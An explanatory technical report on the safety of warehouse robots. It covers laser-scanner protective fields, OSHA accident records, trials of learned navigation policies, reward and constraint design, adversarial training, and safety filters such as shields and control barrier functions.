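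The robot in the earlier stopping calculation needs 1.2 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. With low ground clearance, new brakes and no reflectors nearby, its field has to be about 1.4 m long at that speed and 4.1 m long at 3 m/s, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The safety controller therefore switches between fields of different sizes as the robot changes speed or turns.

Engineers have reason to keep the protective field small, because a longer one makes the vehicle stop more often and need more clear space around it (SICK, *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, 2021). By default, a scanner has to detect an object in two successive scans before it triggers a stop. Engineers can raise that number so that dust doesn't halt the vehicle, but each extra 40-millisecond scan adds 6 cm of travel at 1.5 m/s, and they have to lengthen the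 field by the same distance.

The formula includes only the vehicle's movement. SICK's scanner manual assumes that the person "recognizes the danger and stands still". If someone keeps walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s after entering the 1.4 m field, they collide about half a second later, while the robot is still moving at 1.2 m/s.

The calculation also fails to protect people if the installer leaves out the supplementary distances. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a summary of a study by Germany's accident insurers, reports that users often ignored these distances or poorly understood how scanners work.

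### What the field misses

The scanner maker SICK says the scan plane should be no higher than 200 mm, so that the scanner can detect a person lying on the floor. At that height, it detects only the legs of a standing person. If a load sticks out half a metre in front of the vehicle at chest height, it reaches the person before the chassis does, but the scanner doesn't measure it. The scanner also misses a hand flat on the floor, which is below the plane, and a tabletop or another truck's raised forks, which are above it.

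People who step into the robot's path from the side get less protection than people ahead of it. In the example above, SICK's formula extends the protective field only about 21 cm beyond the loaded vehicle on each side. If someone steps out from between two racks a metre ahead of the robot, the scanner triggers the stop too late, as at the blind corner described earlier. Only the navigation policy can slow the robot before the person appears.

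Docking creates another gap in protection. A forklift has to drive its forks under a pallet, and the pallet would trip the protective field, so engineers shrink the field or switch it off for the last stretch. On SICK's forklift, the rear scanner cannot monitor the area reliably while the forks are down, so the safety controller limits the speed to 0.3 m/s. That gives most people time to step aside, but it doesn't help someone who is against a rack and has no room to move.

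The certified stop also depends on whatever selects the smaller field. If the navigation software could shrink the field whenever it computed that the vehicle was docking, the stop would be only as reliable as that software. SICK therefore requires the parts that switch fields to meet the same safety level as the stop itself. It also warns that a person may already be inside the new field when the switch happens.

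The vehicle can also restart too soon. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* summarises a Washington State investigation into a death at a water-bottling plant in December 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped with its forks raised. Investigators believe a worker reached under the forks, outside the area the sensors covered, to remove a strip of plastic wrap. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its task and the forks came down on him.

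Workers were supposed to press the emergency stop first, according to the manufacturer's manual. But loose plastic often set off these alarms, so the workers' safety depended on remembering that step every time. SICK's forklift kit also restarts by itself, two seconds after the protective field clears. *Laser scanner*, a German guidance document on transfer cars (which carry loads between conveyors), instead requires someone to find and remove the cause of the stop, then confirm the restart by hand. This is safer but takes more labor. SICK plans for about 20 protective stops per vehicle per day, so a fleet of 50 would need about 1,000 manual restarts a day.

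### What the accident records contain

The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* reproduces entry 116785.015 from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's summaries of workplace accidents it has investigated. On 24 May 2019, a worker was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle (AGV). Someone had changed the software to treat an area previously off-limits to the vehicle as free. The AGV put down a pallet of tile where the worker stood and pinned her between two pallets. A co-worker pressed the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The worker dislocated and broke her hip.

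The AGV's navigation may have worked as designed but with an incorrect map. A learned policy given the same map could have made the same mistake. It isn't clear from the entry whether the vehicle had a scanner or, if it did, whether the scanner's field was reduced while the vehicle set down the load.

In the other case, OSHA's entry 138450.015, a worker was repairing one AGV when a second drove up and broke his leg with its forks. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* dates the injury to 12 June 2021. The date and injury match OSHA severe injury report 2021064790, reproduced in RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*, which names the Missouri plant and adds that the first vehicle had stalled. If the second AGV was driving forks first with the forks down, a system like SICK's would have had no reliable field in that direction. A rule that closed the route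 whenever a vehicle stalled might have prevented the injury, as a similar rule would have kept Amazon's second drone from hitting the crane.

Eighteen months later, an AGV at the same plant hit a pallet jack and pushed it into a worker, who was caught against a column, according to RecallCheck. The worker needed leg surgery.

A vehicle can also kill someone far outside its protective field. *OSHA's most interesting cases*, in Safety+Health, describes a truck that hit a storage rack at 5 mph in December 2020 while changing from manual to automated operation. The rack collapsed and killed a worker 200 feet away.

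These records don't identify the control software, so they neither show nor rule out that a learned policy was at fault, though a classical system is much more likely in vehicles of that age. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* has columns for details such as the date, industry and a short description, but none for software. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) noted in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that robot injuries had no standard classification code, which makes them hard to count.

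The written descriptions often don't help. The description in RecallCheck's *Coca-Cola Refreshments* is a single sentence stating that an AGV struck an employee, whose left leg was broken. Even the label "AGV" is unreliable. In RecallCheck's *JOHN DEERE COMPANY*, employees were driving the "automated guided vehicles" themselves, and in a 2019 report reproduced by RecallCheck, a worker was operating one manually when it swung into another.

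### Why the injury counts can't settle the question

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, which led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Ordinary forklifts hurt far more people. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Cites Shipping Company After Man Suffers Leg Amputation, Crushed Pelvis* (2021) quotes federal figures of 614 forklift deaths from 2011 to 2017, about 88 a year, and more than 7,000 forklift injuries a year that kept people off work.

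This doesn't show that mobile robots are safer, since there were also far more forklifts. A fair comparison needs the hours each kind of vehicle worked near people and the same definition of injury for both. Even the forklift figures depend heavily on how injury is defined. *Firefly*, a paper on sensors for factories, cites an OSHA estimate of 35,000 serious forklift injuries a year, about five times as many.

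To find out whether learning adds risk, investigators would also need to know which robots used it. Suppose learned policies had steered three of the 23 robots. If robots with learned policies accounted for 5 per cent of all robot hours, their accident rate would be almost three times that of the other robots. If they accounted for 20 per cent, their rate would be 40 per cent lower. The accident reports don't include how many of the 23 robots used learned policies, or what share of all robot hours such policies accounted for.

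Claims that automation makes warehouses safer often rest on expectations. HR Dive reports that the National Safety Council thinks mobile robots may be able to reduce injuries. *CARVS* (2026), a paper on routing robots in a fulfilment centre, treats collisions with people as negligible on the grounds that the robots reliably avoid people and workers can easily step through the gaps. That assumption is reasonable for a study of routing, but it isn't a measured collision rate. A site's total injury rate wouldn't show how often robots hit people either, because many warehouse injuries come from lifting, and robots can change how fast people have to work.

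### Trials of learned navigation

*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) tested learned navigation policies called COMPASS on a real industrial transport robot, the iw.hub, in a research centre. The test counted collisions and protective stops separately, and both occurred in two of the scenarios, so the scanner didn't prevent every collision. In the scenario with a distant goal hidden from view, the physical robot also used a global planner that the simulated copy lacked, which makes that scenario a poor test of the gap between simulation and reality.

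Protective stops are worth counting because they show how often the scanner had to stop the robot when the policy did not. Two robots may both finish a shift without touching anyone, but if one robot's policy triggers the scanner once and the other's triggers it 20 times, the second policy relies far more on a protective field with known gaps.

Simulated comparisons of learned and classical planners have conflicting results. In a simulated factory with 15 moving agents, *Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* (2025) reports success rates of 4 to 32 per cent for learned planners and 24 to 64 per cent for classical ones. With no agents present, the learned planners still ranged from 8 to 92 per cent, against 80 to 96 for the classical ones, so some learned planners evidently had trouble with stationary obstacles too.

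*A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) found that a planner trained by reinforcement learning collided less often than a classical one, the dynamic window approach. The learned planner collided in 17.3 per cent of runs and the classical planner in 23.4 per cent, with the same global planner guiding both. The dynamic window approach treats pedestrians as stationary, so it was a weak baseline. Both collision rates would be unacceptable in a warehouse if every collision caused an injury.

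A simulated collision doesn't always correspond to a real one. *DUGM-R* (2026) tested a learned planner in a simulated hospital and recorded a collision whenever the robot came within about 10 cm of an obstacle. On a vehicle with a protective field, the scanner would normally have triggered a stop before it got that close. Many of the simulated collisions would therefore have been delays, except where the obstacle was in the scanner's blind spots.

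Learned control of forklifts is at an earlier stage. Oishi, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-Based Forklift Learning System Enabling Zero-Shot Sim2Real Without Real-World Data*, trained a camera-based DRL policy in simulation and ran it on a 1/14-scale forklift, which loaded pallets successfully in 60 per cent of trials. *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data* (2026) still used a 1/14-scale machine, and the system in *Heterogeneous Multi-Expert Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Goal Tasks in Autonomous Forklifts* (2026) was tested only in simulation. A full-size truck with the same proportions and materials as the model would weigh about 2,700 times as much, so a bump that is harmless in the laboratory could kill someone in a warehouse.

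### Should a learned component be able to stop the robot, or keep it moving?

Michael Bearman takes the strict position in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), and the difficulty of proving a detector reliable supports him. According to SICK, a protective function that uses a safety scanner can reach at most performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. (That figure covers faults in the equipment, not people it was never designed to detect.)

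Suppose a network had to meet the same target by recognising people. If a vehicle runs 20 hours a day and meets someone once an hour, the network must miss fewer than one person in a million. By the calculation in the section on benchmarks, showing this requires about three million encounters without a miss, which would take one vehicle about 400 years. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in five months, but someone would have to find out about every miss, and retraining the network would put the earlier evidence in doubt.

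Some engineers leave hardware they trust in practice out of the safety argument. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot with an onboard lidar that stops it near obstacles. The certified argument relies instead on a light curtain around the workspace, because nobody had established the lidar function's performance level or its independence from the rest of the robot. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a library robot detected most objects in its way, but its camera had no safety rating, so the evaluators counted the bumpers as its protection and treated obstacle avoidance as a convenience.

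Learned perception could address some of the scanner's weaknesses. A scanner responds the same way to a strip of plastic and a leg, and in the bottling plant the frequent false alarms were part of what made the vehicle dangerous. A camera-based neural network that recognised a person under the forks could have kept the vehicle stopped after the plastic was gone. It could also monitor the space above the scan plane.

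*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a network that helped keep a factory robot from hitting people. The network used three-dimensional data to estimate how much of the space around the robot's workstation was occupied, so it did not have to distinguish people from boxes. The robot stopped if more than 0.1 per cent of the inner zone was occupied, and slowed to 70 per cent of normal speed if only the outer zone was occupied. The network repeatedly triggered these responses as workers came to load materials. The paper calls it a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

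Much of the disagreement disappears if the network can trigger extra stops but cannot override the scanner's. The scanner still works as before when the network misses someone. If the network mistakes a box for a person, the vehicle loses a few seconds. The remaining danger is that workers come to rely on the network and step closer to the vehicle than they otherwise would.

Warehouse operators would gain more if the network could do the opposite and keep the vehicle moving when it classifies an object in the protective field as a box. That would eliminate many of the 20 daily stops, but one wrong classification could send the vehicle into a person the scanner had already detected.

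## Can better training make a policy safer?

A better navigation policy would trigger a warehouse robot's protective stops less often and make the robot safer where its protective field has gaps. Engineers can try to improve a policy by changing the reward, the simulated situations, the network's memory or the recordings it learns from, and each change addresses a different failure.

### When a collision is worth the risk

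Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points for every step and 20 points for a collision. A shortcut between two people saves 10 steps but carries a 2 per cent risk of hitting one of them. The shortcut gains $10\times0.1=1.0$ point and loses an average of $0.02\times20=0.4$ points to collisions, so the policy with the highest expected reward takes it. More data or a better algorithm would only make the robot take the shortcut more consistently. Raising the penalty just above 50 would make that policy avoid this shortcut, but it would still take one that saves 10 steps with a 1 per cent risk.

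Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a way to find out how much risk a reward function allows. They compare the total reward $G$ for completing a trip, for crashing halfway and for staying parked. Driving and parking score equally at the success probability $p$ for which

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

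If a car gets 10 points for completing a 10 km trip, loses 90 for crashing halfway and gets nothing for staying parked, then driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of completing the trip is $p=0.9$. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward even if the car crashes almost once every 95 km.

Knox and colleagues were able to evaluate nine published reward functions, and seven of them gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. All nine are research designs from 2021 or earlier, so they may not resemble the rewards that companies use now.

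A large penalty for crashes can teach an untrained policy to stand still, because it crashes often however it drives. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

A larger penalty for collisions may not make a robot keep farther from people. If the reward penalizes only contact, passing 1 mm from an obstacle scores as well as passing 10 cm away, and the closer path is usually shorter. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not detect. With a penalty for contact alone, the arm passed within 9.6 mm of them. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

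Hao then added a penalty that began 8 cm from each pillar and grew as the arm came closer. The arm kept 47.9 mm away, and its path became about 19 per cent longer. When the pillars were nearly twice as thick as in training, the arm reached its goal without a collision in more than 88 per cent of runs, compared with under 10 per cent without the added penalty. Hao tested an arm rather than a vehicle, but a contact-only penalty is also the same for a robot driving past a shelf, however close it gets without touching.

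### A limit instead of a price

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, engineers set a limit on harm instead of a price for it:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected total cost of a run, such as its number of collisions, and $d$ is the limit on $J_C$. In an exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy has a reward of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a reward of 70 and a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy because its reward is higher, but only the second is within the limit.

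Algorithms often handle the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, a price per unit of cost that changes during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the resulting problem as

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\right].$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

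$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it.

In the shortcut example, suppose the limit is one collision per 100 runs, $\lambda$ starts at 20, $\eta$ is 100 and the long way round is free of collisions. The robot takes the shortcut and collides in 2 per cent of runs, so each update raises $\lambda$ by 1. Once $\lambda$ passes 50, the long way scores better than the shortcut, and the robot switches to it. Its collision rate drops to zero, so $\lambda$ falls until the shortcut scores better again. From then on, $\lambda$ swings around 50, and the robot takes the shortcut about half the time.

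Its average collision rate is then 1 per cent, as required. But whenever it takes the shortcut, the two people still face a 2 per cent risk. A limit on the average does not guarantee that any single run is safe, because 99 clean runs and one that injures somebody also satisfy it.

Summing the cost over a run can also hide a crash. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained drones to fly around cylinders. The cost per step is between 1 and 2 inside an obstacle and about $e^{-4s}$ at $s$ metres outside it. Flying half a metre from an obstacle for 300 steps adds up to about 41, while ten steps inside one add up to at most 20. A limit of 30 on the sum would therefore reject the safe flight and allow the crash.

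They therefore limited a smooth approximation of the worst step's cost,

$$C=\frac1\kappa\log\left(\frac1T\sum_{t}e^{\kappa c_t}\right),$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\kappa=20$ makes the largest costs dominate. They trained by calculating directly how each weight affects the simulated flight, instead of by trial and error, but the multiplier works the same way. The table gives percentages of 10,240 simulated flights. The drone could pass through the cylinders, so a flight could include a collision and still reach the goal.

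| Training | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Fixed price of 16 | 67.9 | 8.7 |
| Fixed price of 32 | 19.4 | 0.3 |
| Loose limit on summed cost | 97.7 | 92.8 |
| Strict limit on summed cost | 10.3 | 4.1 |
| Limit on the worst step, adjustable price | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Earlier method with a different fixed penalty | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The adjustable penalty started at 8 and settled at 2.29, below the fixed penalty of 4 under which the drone flew through nearly everything. The drone may have learned to make detours while the penalty was high early in training, and a lower penalty was then enough to maintain them.

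The earlier method in the last row had no collisions, so a well-chosen fixed penalty can be safer than a limit. However, it performed poorly when conditions changed. With eight cylinders instead of four, it reached the goal in 58.3 per cent of flights, compared with 99.0 per cent for the new method. Even with the new method, the drone went at least 19 cm into a cylinder in one flight out of 20.

Tan and colleagues set the limit on $C$ at 0.35 in training, but the policy averaged 0.57 in the four-cylinder test. Every test route was obstructed, which probably made the test harder than training. A policy can therefore exceed its limit when the mix of situations differs from training.

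Designers can also set several limits. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) describes a robot that follows one person through a crowd, with separate limits on approaching other people and fixed obstacles, so that the limit for people can be stricter.

### Varying the simulator

*Domain randomisation* addresses the sim-to-real gap. Each training run uses different values for properties such as friction, mass, delay and sensor noise, so the policy can't rely on one simulator's exact behaviour.

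*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares policies trained with and without randomisation. On one simulated trail, the policy trained without randomisation stayed upright in 95 per cent of runs, and two policies trained with it did so in 91 and 94 per cent. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without it caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall, although their simulated scores had shown no sign of the problem.

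Training with randomisation usually improves the average score over all the variations, so a rare variation has little influence on the policy. Suppose one training run in 100 takes place on ice, where the robot crashes half the time. With a penalty of 20 points per crash, those crashes lower the average score by $0.01\times0.5\times20=0.1$ points per run, the same as one extra step. If the robot can't detect ice, slowing down everywhere would lower it by more than that, so the highest-scoring policy doesn't slow down.

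The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that randomising training conditions very broadly makes a policy conservative and less precise. For example, putting ice in half the training runs would make the robot slow on dry floors too. The textbook advises measuring the real machine first and randomising what remains uncertain.

### Training against an attacker

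Random variation seldom produces the most dangerous encounters. *Adversarial training* creates them deliberately, using a second program that alters each scene to make the policy fail. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write the objective for driving as

$$\max_\theta\min_\psi\ \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi_\theta,\phi')\right],$$

where $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the weights of the policy and of the attacking program, and $\phi'$ is the altered traffic scene.

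The attacker does best by creating crashes that nobody could avoid, such as a car that comes out of a blind spot and hits the policy's car from behind. The policy then receives the same large penalty whatever it does, so it learns nothing about which action was better and may become overcautious. Mei and colleagues therefore trained the attacker to favour scenes that a rule-based driver could survive, and chose scenes to match the policy's current ability. The method reduced collisions in normal and adversarial traffic, and needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with. But if the rule-based driver fails in a scene that a better driver could survive, the policy may miss useful practice.

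Training a policy against attacks only partly protects it from new ones. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), a driving policy was trained on corrections for its own failures. Its failure rate fell by 43 to 100 per cent on the scenes used for tuning, depending on the setting, and by 30 to 37.5 per cent on new scenes, where it also drove more cautiously.

Training on too many adversarial scenes can make ordinary driving worse. *RiskStage* (2026) varied the share of adversarial scenes used to train three end-to-end models. On recorded adversarial scenes, all three collided least when every training scene was adversarial. In closed-loop tests, they scored best when 25 or 50 per cent of the training scenes were adversarial. Similarly, the maze policy described earlier crashed more with a working lidar after training with a faulty one.

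### Memory

Memory helps a policy when its current observations don't include everything it needs to know, and in some tasks a policy fails without it. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) compared drone policies with and without memory in simulated airspace. With three intruding aircraft, the policy without memory never exceeded a success rate of about 10 per cent. The policy with memory exceeded 75 per cent at every stage of training, which went up to ten intruders.

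How much memory helps a policy depends on the task. In Xu and colleagues' 2022 moving-wall test, the best policy with memory succeeded 15 percentage points more often than the policy without it. With randomly moving boxes, the gap was only two points. The robot could often dodge a box at the last moment, but it had to decide early whether to pass the walls or wait.

A longer memory can also make a policy worse. Among fixed obstacles, extending the Transformer's memory from four observations to eight cut its success rate from 68 to 46 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant history makes it harder to learn a policy that works in new places.

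The same study compared memory with three other methods on BARN obstacle courses. The table shows the results on 50 unfamiliar simulated courses and in nine runs on a physical robot. Unless noted, the learned policies trained on 50 courses.

| Method | Simulated success (%) | Average time to goal in simulation (s) | Physical successes out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRL | 65 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Memory of four observations | 68 | – | 7 |
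| Collision limit with a multiplier | 74 | 8.6 | 6 |
| Planning with a learned model of the robot's motion | 70 | 24.7 | 6 |
| Ordinary DRL, 250 courses | 74 | – | 9 |
| Dynamic window approach (classical) | 82 | 35.6 | 8 |

Ordinary DRL succeeded in 43 per cent of simulated runs when it trained on only five courses, so the variety of training courses made a large difference. Memory hardly helped in simulation but apparently helped a great deal on the physical robot, though nine runs are too few to rank the better methods. The collision limit helped mainly on unfamiliar courses, since ordinary DRL succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on its training courses with or without the limit. None of these methods succeeded as often in simulation as the classical planner.

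### NavRL++

Later work combined several of these methods. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, used PPO to train a policy that chose velocities for a simulated drone with a top speed of 2 m/s. The drone crossed 40 by 40 m fields containing 300 to 400 fixed obstacles. Half of the test settings also had 60 to 100 moving obstacles, which travelled at up to 1.5 m/s and changed direction randomly at least once every two seconds. The policy's input included two seconds of history for up to five moving obstacles.

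The team first trained the policy without disturbances, then measured how much each one lowered its success rate among moving obstacles.

| Disturbance | How the team simulated it | Loss in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failure | Each detected moving obstacle goes missing with probability 0.3 | More than 5 |
| Sensor noise | Random errors in distances and in estimated positions and speeds | About 1–3 |
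| Delay | Up to 0.1 s for inputs, or up to 0.04 s for commands | About 1–3 each |
| Control response | Motors respond up to 40 per cent more weakly or strongly | About 1–3 |
| All together | – | More than 10, and more than 15 in the densest fields |

Missed detections did the most damage, so a better detector would probably help this drone more than faster electronics.

The team then continued training with all the disturbances switched on. In tests with the same disturbances, the success rate over all fields rose from 90.5 to 94.1 per cent, so failures fell by more than a third. The same extra training cut the success rate of a network without memory from 92.9 to 77.3 per cent.

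Nearly all of that loss occurred in fields without moving obstacles, where success fell from about 99 to 69 per cent. When moving obstacles were added to the same fields, success stayed near 86 per cent. This is odd, because moving obstacles should make the task harder. Perhaps the network had always trained among moving obstacles and responded badly when there were none.

Memory helps with missed detections because the history contains five snapshots of each moving obstacle. If each snapshot misses a person independently with probability 0.3, all five miss them only 0.24 per cent of the time. But real misses often affect several snapshots in a row. A person behind a pillar can be missing from all five, and training with independent misses gives the policy little practice with such cases.

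In the densest fields with moving obstacles, the fully trained policy still failed in 16 per cent of runs. In Gazebo, a different simulator, it failed in 19 of 100 runs, compared with 43 for a classical planner designed for moving obstacles. Some failures may have been timeouts, but Xu, Jin and Shimada acknowledge that the collision rate in dense crowds is still too high to ignore in safety-critical uses. With only fixed obstacles, the policy succeeded almost every time in both simulators.

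Lowering the drone's top speed to 1.5 m/s reduced its success rate among moving obstacles from 88 to 81 per cent, possibly because it could no longer outrun the fastest ones. The team also ran the policy on a physical drone and a four-legged robot among pedestrians, without retraining. These trials show that the policy can transfer to physical robots, but the team reported no failure rate, and a separate safety filter could change the policy's commands.

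### Learning from recorded crashes

Recordings of good driving contain few examples of what happens just before a crash. Adding recorded crashes could fill that gap, as long as the network doesn't copy them. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, used *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from recordings without further trial and error. Value networks, which estimate how good each action is, learned from both successes and crashes. The policy learned only from successes, by maximising

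$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}\left[e^{\beta A(s,a)}\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, as in PPO. With $\beta=1$, as in the experiment, an action one point better than expected gets a weight of 2.7, and an action one point worse gets 0.37. The weight never reaches zero, so if the average included crashes, the policy would partly copy the actions that caused them.

The team recorded 200,000 steps in one simulated room, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. It then tested the policies in that room and two others, all with fixed obstacles.

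| Training | Collisions, all rooms (%) | Collisions, hardest room (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successes | 13.1 | 30.7 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, successes only | 12.3 | 27.4 |
| The same with crashes mixed in | 14.8 | 32.4 |
| Crashes used only to estimate values | 10.9 | 25.3 |

Mixing crash data into the training data made the policy worse, but using it only for the value estimates made the policy better. The second method had the fewest collisions in every room, but its lead over training on successes alone was 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 50 tasks per room and three trials. Its advantage over the mixed version may also come partly from using a smaller share of crashes, which made up 1.5 per cent of the samples for its value networks, compared with 10 per cent of the data in the mixed version.

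Even with the best method, the robot collided with something in one of every four runs in the hardest room, although it drove at no more than 0.5 m/s and nothing else was moving. The recorded crashes came from a single policy in a single room, so they contained no examples of the mistakes a robot might make elsewhere.

### Conditions nobody simulated

Training changes a policy only according to its results in the situations it practises or on the recordings it learns from. If overhanging loads never appear in that data, a policy that would brake for one and a policy that would drive into it can score equally well, and the results give no basis for favouring the first.

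*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a policy trained only among vertical cylinders. When the researchers added a horizontal obstacle to the test, the policy succeeded in 46 per cent of runs. A horizontal bar is an ordinary obstacle, and the designers could have included one in training if they had expected it to matter.

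Policies and perception networks often work somewhat beyond their training range, but it is hard to predict how far. *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (2026) tested a network that maps obstacles for a robot using a camera mounted elsewhere in the room. In training, the camera was never more than 2 m off centre along one axis. At 2.5 m, the map still matched the true layout well, with an overlap score of 0.88 out of 1. At 3 m, the score dropped to 0.48, which a test at 2.5 m alone would not have revealed.

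Some kinds of training help robots handle surprises. Hao's robot arm kept extra distance from pillars of every size, so it could avoid thicker ones without detecting that they had changed. A robot trained to slow down and leave room has more time to react when something unfamiliar appears. This protection fails when the surprise is larger than the margin, or when a false sensor reading makes the robot misjudge its distance.

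Training can lower the average failure rate in conditions like those simulated, and sometimes in nearby ones, but it can't set an upper bound on failures in conditions that nobody included in training. Engineers can estimate this risk by leaving one kind of obstacle or fault out of training, then testing the policy on it. But they have to think of the obstacle or fault first, so the test may miss the surprises that matter most.

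## Can a separate safeguard stop a dangerous command?

Training can't limit failures in conditions nobody simulated, so some designers add a *safety filter*, a second component that checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any that are unsafe. The policy can be a network too large to analyse, as long as the filter is simple enough for engineers to prove properties of it. The warehouse safety scanner works on the same principle.

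A filter has to look ahead, because an action that breaks no rule now can still make a later failure unavoidable (*Human-AI Safety*, 2024). It should check whether the robot will still have a safe option after carrying out the command. The methods below differ in how they check this.

Safeguards differ in how they intervene. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) distinguish three methods: removing unsafe commands before the policy chooses, replacing the policy's command with one already known to be safe, and changing the policy's command to the nearest safe one.

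### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the filter in advance. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language that can express timing, and supply a simplified model of the robot's surroundings with a finite number of states. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and finds every state from which the robot can obey the rule forever, even if the surroundings always make the worst possible move. The resulting *shield* blocks commands that lead out of those states. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the shield makes it brake while it can still stop.

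The robot then never breaks the rule, in training or in use, whatever the policy has learned. This guarantee holds only if the model of the surroundings includes everything that can happen in them. For example, if the model assumes that people never move faster than a walk, the robot could break the rule when someone runs.

The model also has to stay small. On a floor divided into 100 by 100 cells, one robot and five people can be arranged in about $10^{24}$ ways, even ignoring their speeds. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect the rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the whole procedure but demonstrates it in small grid worlds, one with a slippery floor beside lava and one with a pursuer.

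### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* replaces the list of states with a formula $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot driving straight at a fixed obstacle, a suitable formula is

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}-m,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the robot's speed, $a$ its strongest braking and $m$ a margin. Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m. It needs 1 m to stop. If the lidar measures 1.5 m, then $h=1.5-1-0.2=0.3$ m, and a command to hold the speed passes for now.

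If the true distance is 0.9 m, however, $h$ is −0.3 m. The robot is already too close to stop in time, and it hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. Proving more theorems about the filter would not help, because its arithmetic was correct and the error was in the distance it was given.

The filter also needs to limit how fast $h$ falls. The usual condition is

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

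where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. At a steady 2 m/s, $h$ falls by 2 m every second. With $\alpha=10$ per second, $h$ may fall at 3 m/s, so the command passes. With $\alpha=1$, it may fall at only 0.3 m/s, and the robot must already brake at 1.7 m/s². A small $\alpha$ makes the robot slow down early and gently, while a large one lets it approach fast and brake hard.

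When a command fails the condition, the filter searches for the closest command that satisfies it. With several obstacles, a single command has to satisfy all the conditions, and sometimes no command does.

In this example full braking always works, because it keeps $h$ constant. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many papers claim a guarantee based on a plausible formula, such as the distance to the obstacle, without showing that the robot's brakes are strong enough to satisfy the condition everywhere.

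Kim simulated robots among ten fixed obstacles, with 100 trials per setting. When the robot had limited acceleration, 87 to 93 per cent of trials ended in collision with a filter that only checked for overlap a step or two ahead. With barrier filters, the same robot had no collisions under cautious tuning but collided in up to 82 per cent of trials under aggressive tuning. When the robot could change its velocity instantly, neither type of filter allowed any collisions. That result is weak evidence that a filter would protect a loaded forklift, which cannot change its velocity instantly.

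The formula above also assumes that the obstacle stays still. For a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the required distance rises from 1.2 m to 2.7 m. Designers can include a maximum walking speed in the formula, but the guarantee then holds only if people walk no faster than that.

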